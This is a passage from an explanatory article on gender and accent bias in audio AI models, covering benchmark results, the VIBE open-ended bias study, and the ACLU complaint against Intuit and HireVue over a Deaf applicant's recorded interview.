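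| Kimi-Audio | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 3% | 27% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

GPT-4o got the gender of every English speaker wrong when they talked about a topic typical of the other gender. The topic influenced every model, but Kimi-Audio followed the voice in every English and Spanish case where the two conflicted. Liu and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they write that all the models follow the content instead of the voice. Misjudging a speaker's gender matters in practice because a model that summarises a meeting has to choose a pronoun for each speaker. In the summaries, "she" was also generally more common for typically female topics.

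A voice doesn't always reveal the speaker's gender, so a product should avoid guessing it. The test avoids part of this problem by checking whether the answer changes with the topic, a change that would be wrong whatever the speaker's gender.

Gemini identified gender almost perfectly from neutral speech, both in this experiment and in the one by Holtermann and colleagues, but often got it wrong when the topic went against a stereotype. GPT-4o's audio model refused to name the speaker's gender in their experiment but usually answered in this one, so a refusal in one test doesn't show that a model will refuse elsewhere. To check whether a test can detect bias, a tester can run it on a system with a known bias, such as one built to raise the pitch of its voice for typically female topics.

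### From multiple choice to longer replies

Multiple-choice tests of audio models, like the question benchmarks for text, are easy to run and score, but people rarely give a chatbot a list of answers to choose from. *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) instead gave 12 models open-ended tasks, such as suggesting hobbies for a speaker or writing a story about an imaginary person. Its gender tests used recordings of 91 actors saying the same sentences.

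Another model extracted attributes such as occupations and hobbies (for example, cooking, hiking or music) from the replies, and the researchers compared how often each one occurred for men and women.

| | Cooking | Hiking | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's voices | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Men's voices | 20% | 45% | 35% |
| Difference | 20 points | 15 points | 5 points |

Half the sum of the differences is 20, so 20 percent of the suggestions to women would have to change to match those to men. The score runs from 0 for identical distributions to 100 for no overlap. Averaged over the 12 models, it was 14.0 for hobbies, 12.1 for stories, 10.6 for shopping advice, 6.1 for film casting and 1.9 for reviews of job candidates. The highest score was 46, for hobby suggestions from the model DeSTA. By the paper's formula, that score means more than half of the two distributions overlap, though Lin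 and colleagues describe it as barely any overlap.

The low score for job candidates is weak evidence that the models treat candidates fairly, because the actors said short, neutral sentences instead of answering interview questions, so the models had almost nothing to assess. In the accent tests, four models scored exactly 0 on this task, which would happen if they gave every speaker the same assessment.

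Since one model's score can vary this much between open-ended tasks, a multiple-choice score is unlikely to predict how much bias a product will show. It can still show that a model reacts to voices at all. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose stereotyped terms in the multiple-choice test and also described men as "analytical" and women as "collaborative" when it wrote profiles. But it was given a man's and a woman's voice together for each profile, which may have exaggerated the contrast. To test directly whether multiple-choice scores predict bias in open-ended tasks, researchers could give the same models the same voices in both formats and compare how the models rank. These studies mostly tested models from 2025, so a company should repeat such tests on the model it uses.

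### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

A dispute over a recorded job interview shows how hard it can be to establish which software affected an applicant. In March 2025, the ACLU and other organisations filed a complaint against Intuit, a software company, and HireVue, which sells interview software. According to Public Justice (2025), a legal organisation involved in the case, the complaint went to Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC on behalf of D.K., an Indigenous and Deaf woman.

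D.K. had worked for Intuit for several tax seasons and received performance bonuses. In 2024 she applied for promotion to seasonal manager, and Intuit asked her to record interview answers on HireVue's platform. According to the complaint, parts of the interview had no subtitles, and Intuit did not provide the human captioner she had requested. Intuit rejected her and advised her to "practice active listening".

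According to the complaint, HireVue's software was likely to transcribe D.K.'s deaf accent badly and then give her a low score based on the faulty transcript. The complaint also says that Intuit had earlier used different software to check whether staff followed a script on customer calls. That software missed some of D.K.'s words and reported that she had departed from the script. Intuit then moved her from phone calls to written chats.

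Both companies told HR Dive, a trade publication, that the complaint is entirely without merit. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, said that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment", and Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If Friedman is right, HireVue's AI never gave the low score suspected in the complaint, and a test of its scoring would be irrelevant to the decision. Records of which features Intuit had switched on should show whether he is right, but the complaint about subtitles and captioning doesn't depend on whether AI scored the interview.

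The case appears to have no public decision as of early December 2026. Public Justice's web page about it, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, describes the allegations but gives no outcome. In October, the ACLU (2026) asked California's civil rights agency to investigate another company, Criteria Corporation. That complaint is mainly about a test of emotional intelligence that resembles diagnostic tests for autism, but it also raises concerns that AI video interviews work less well for disabled applicants and people with accents.
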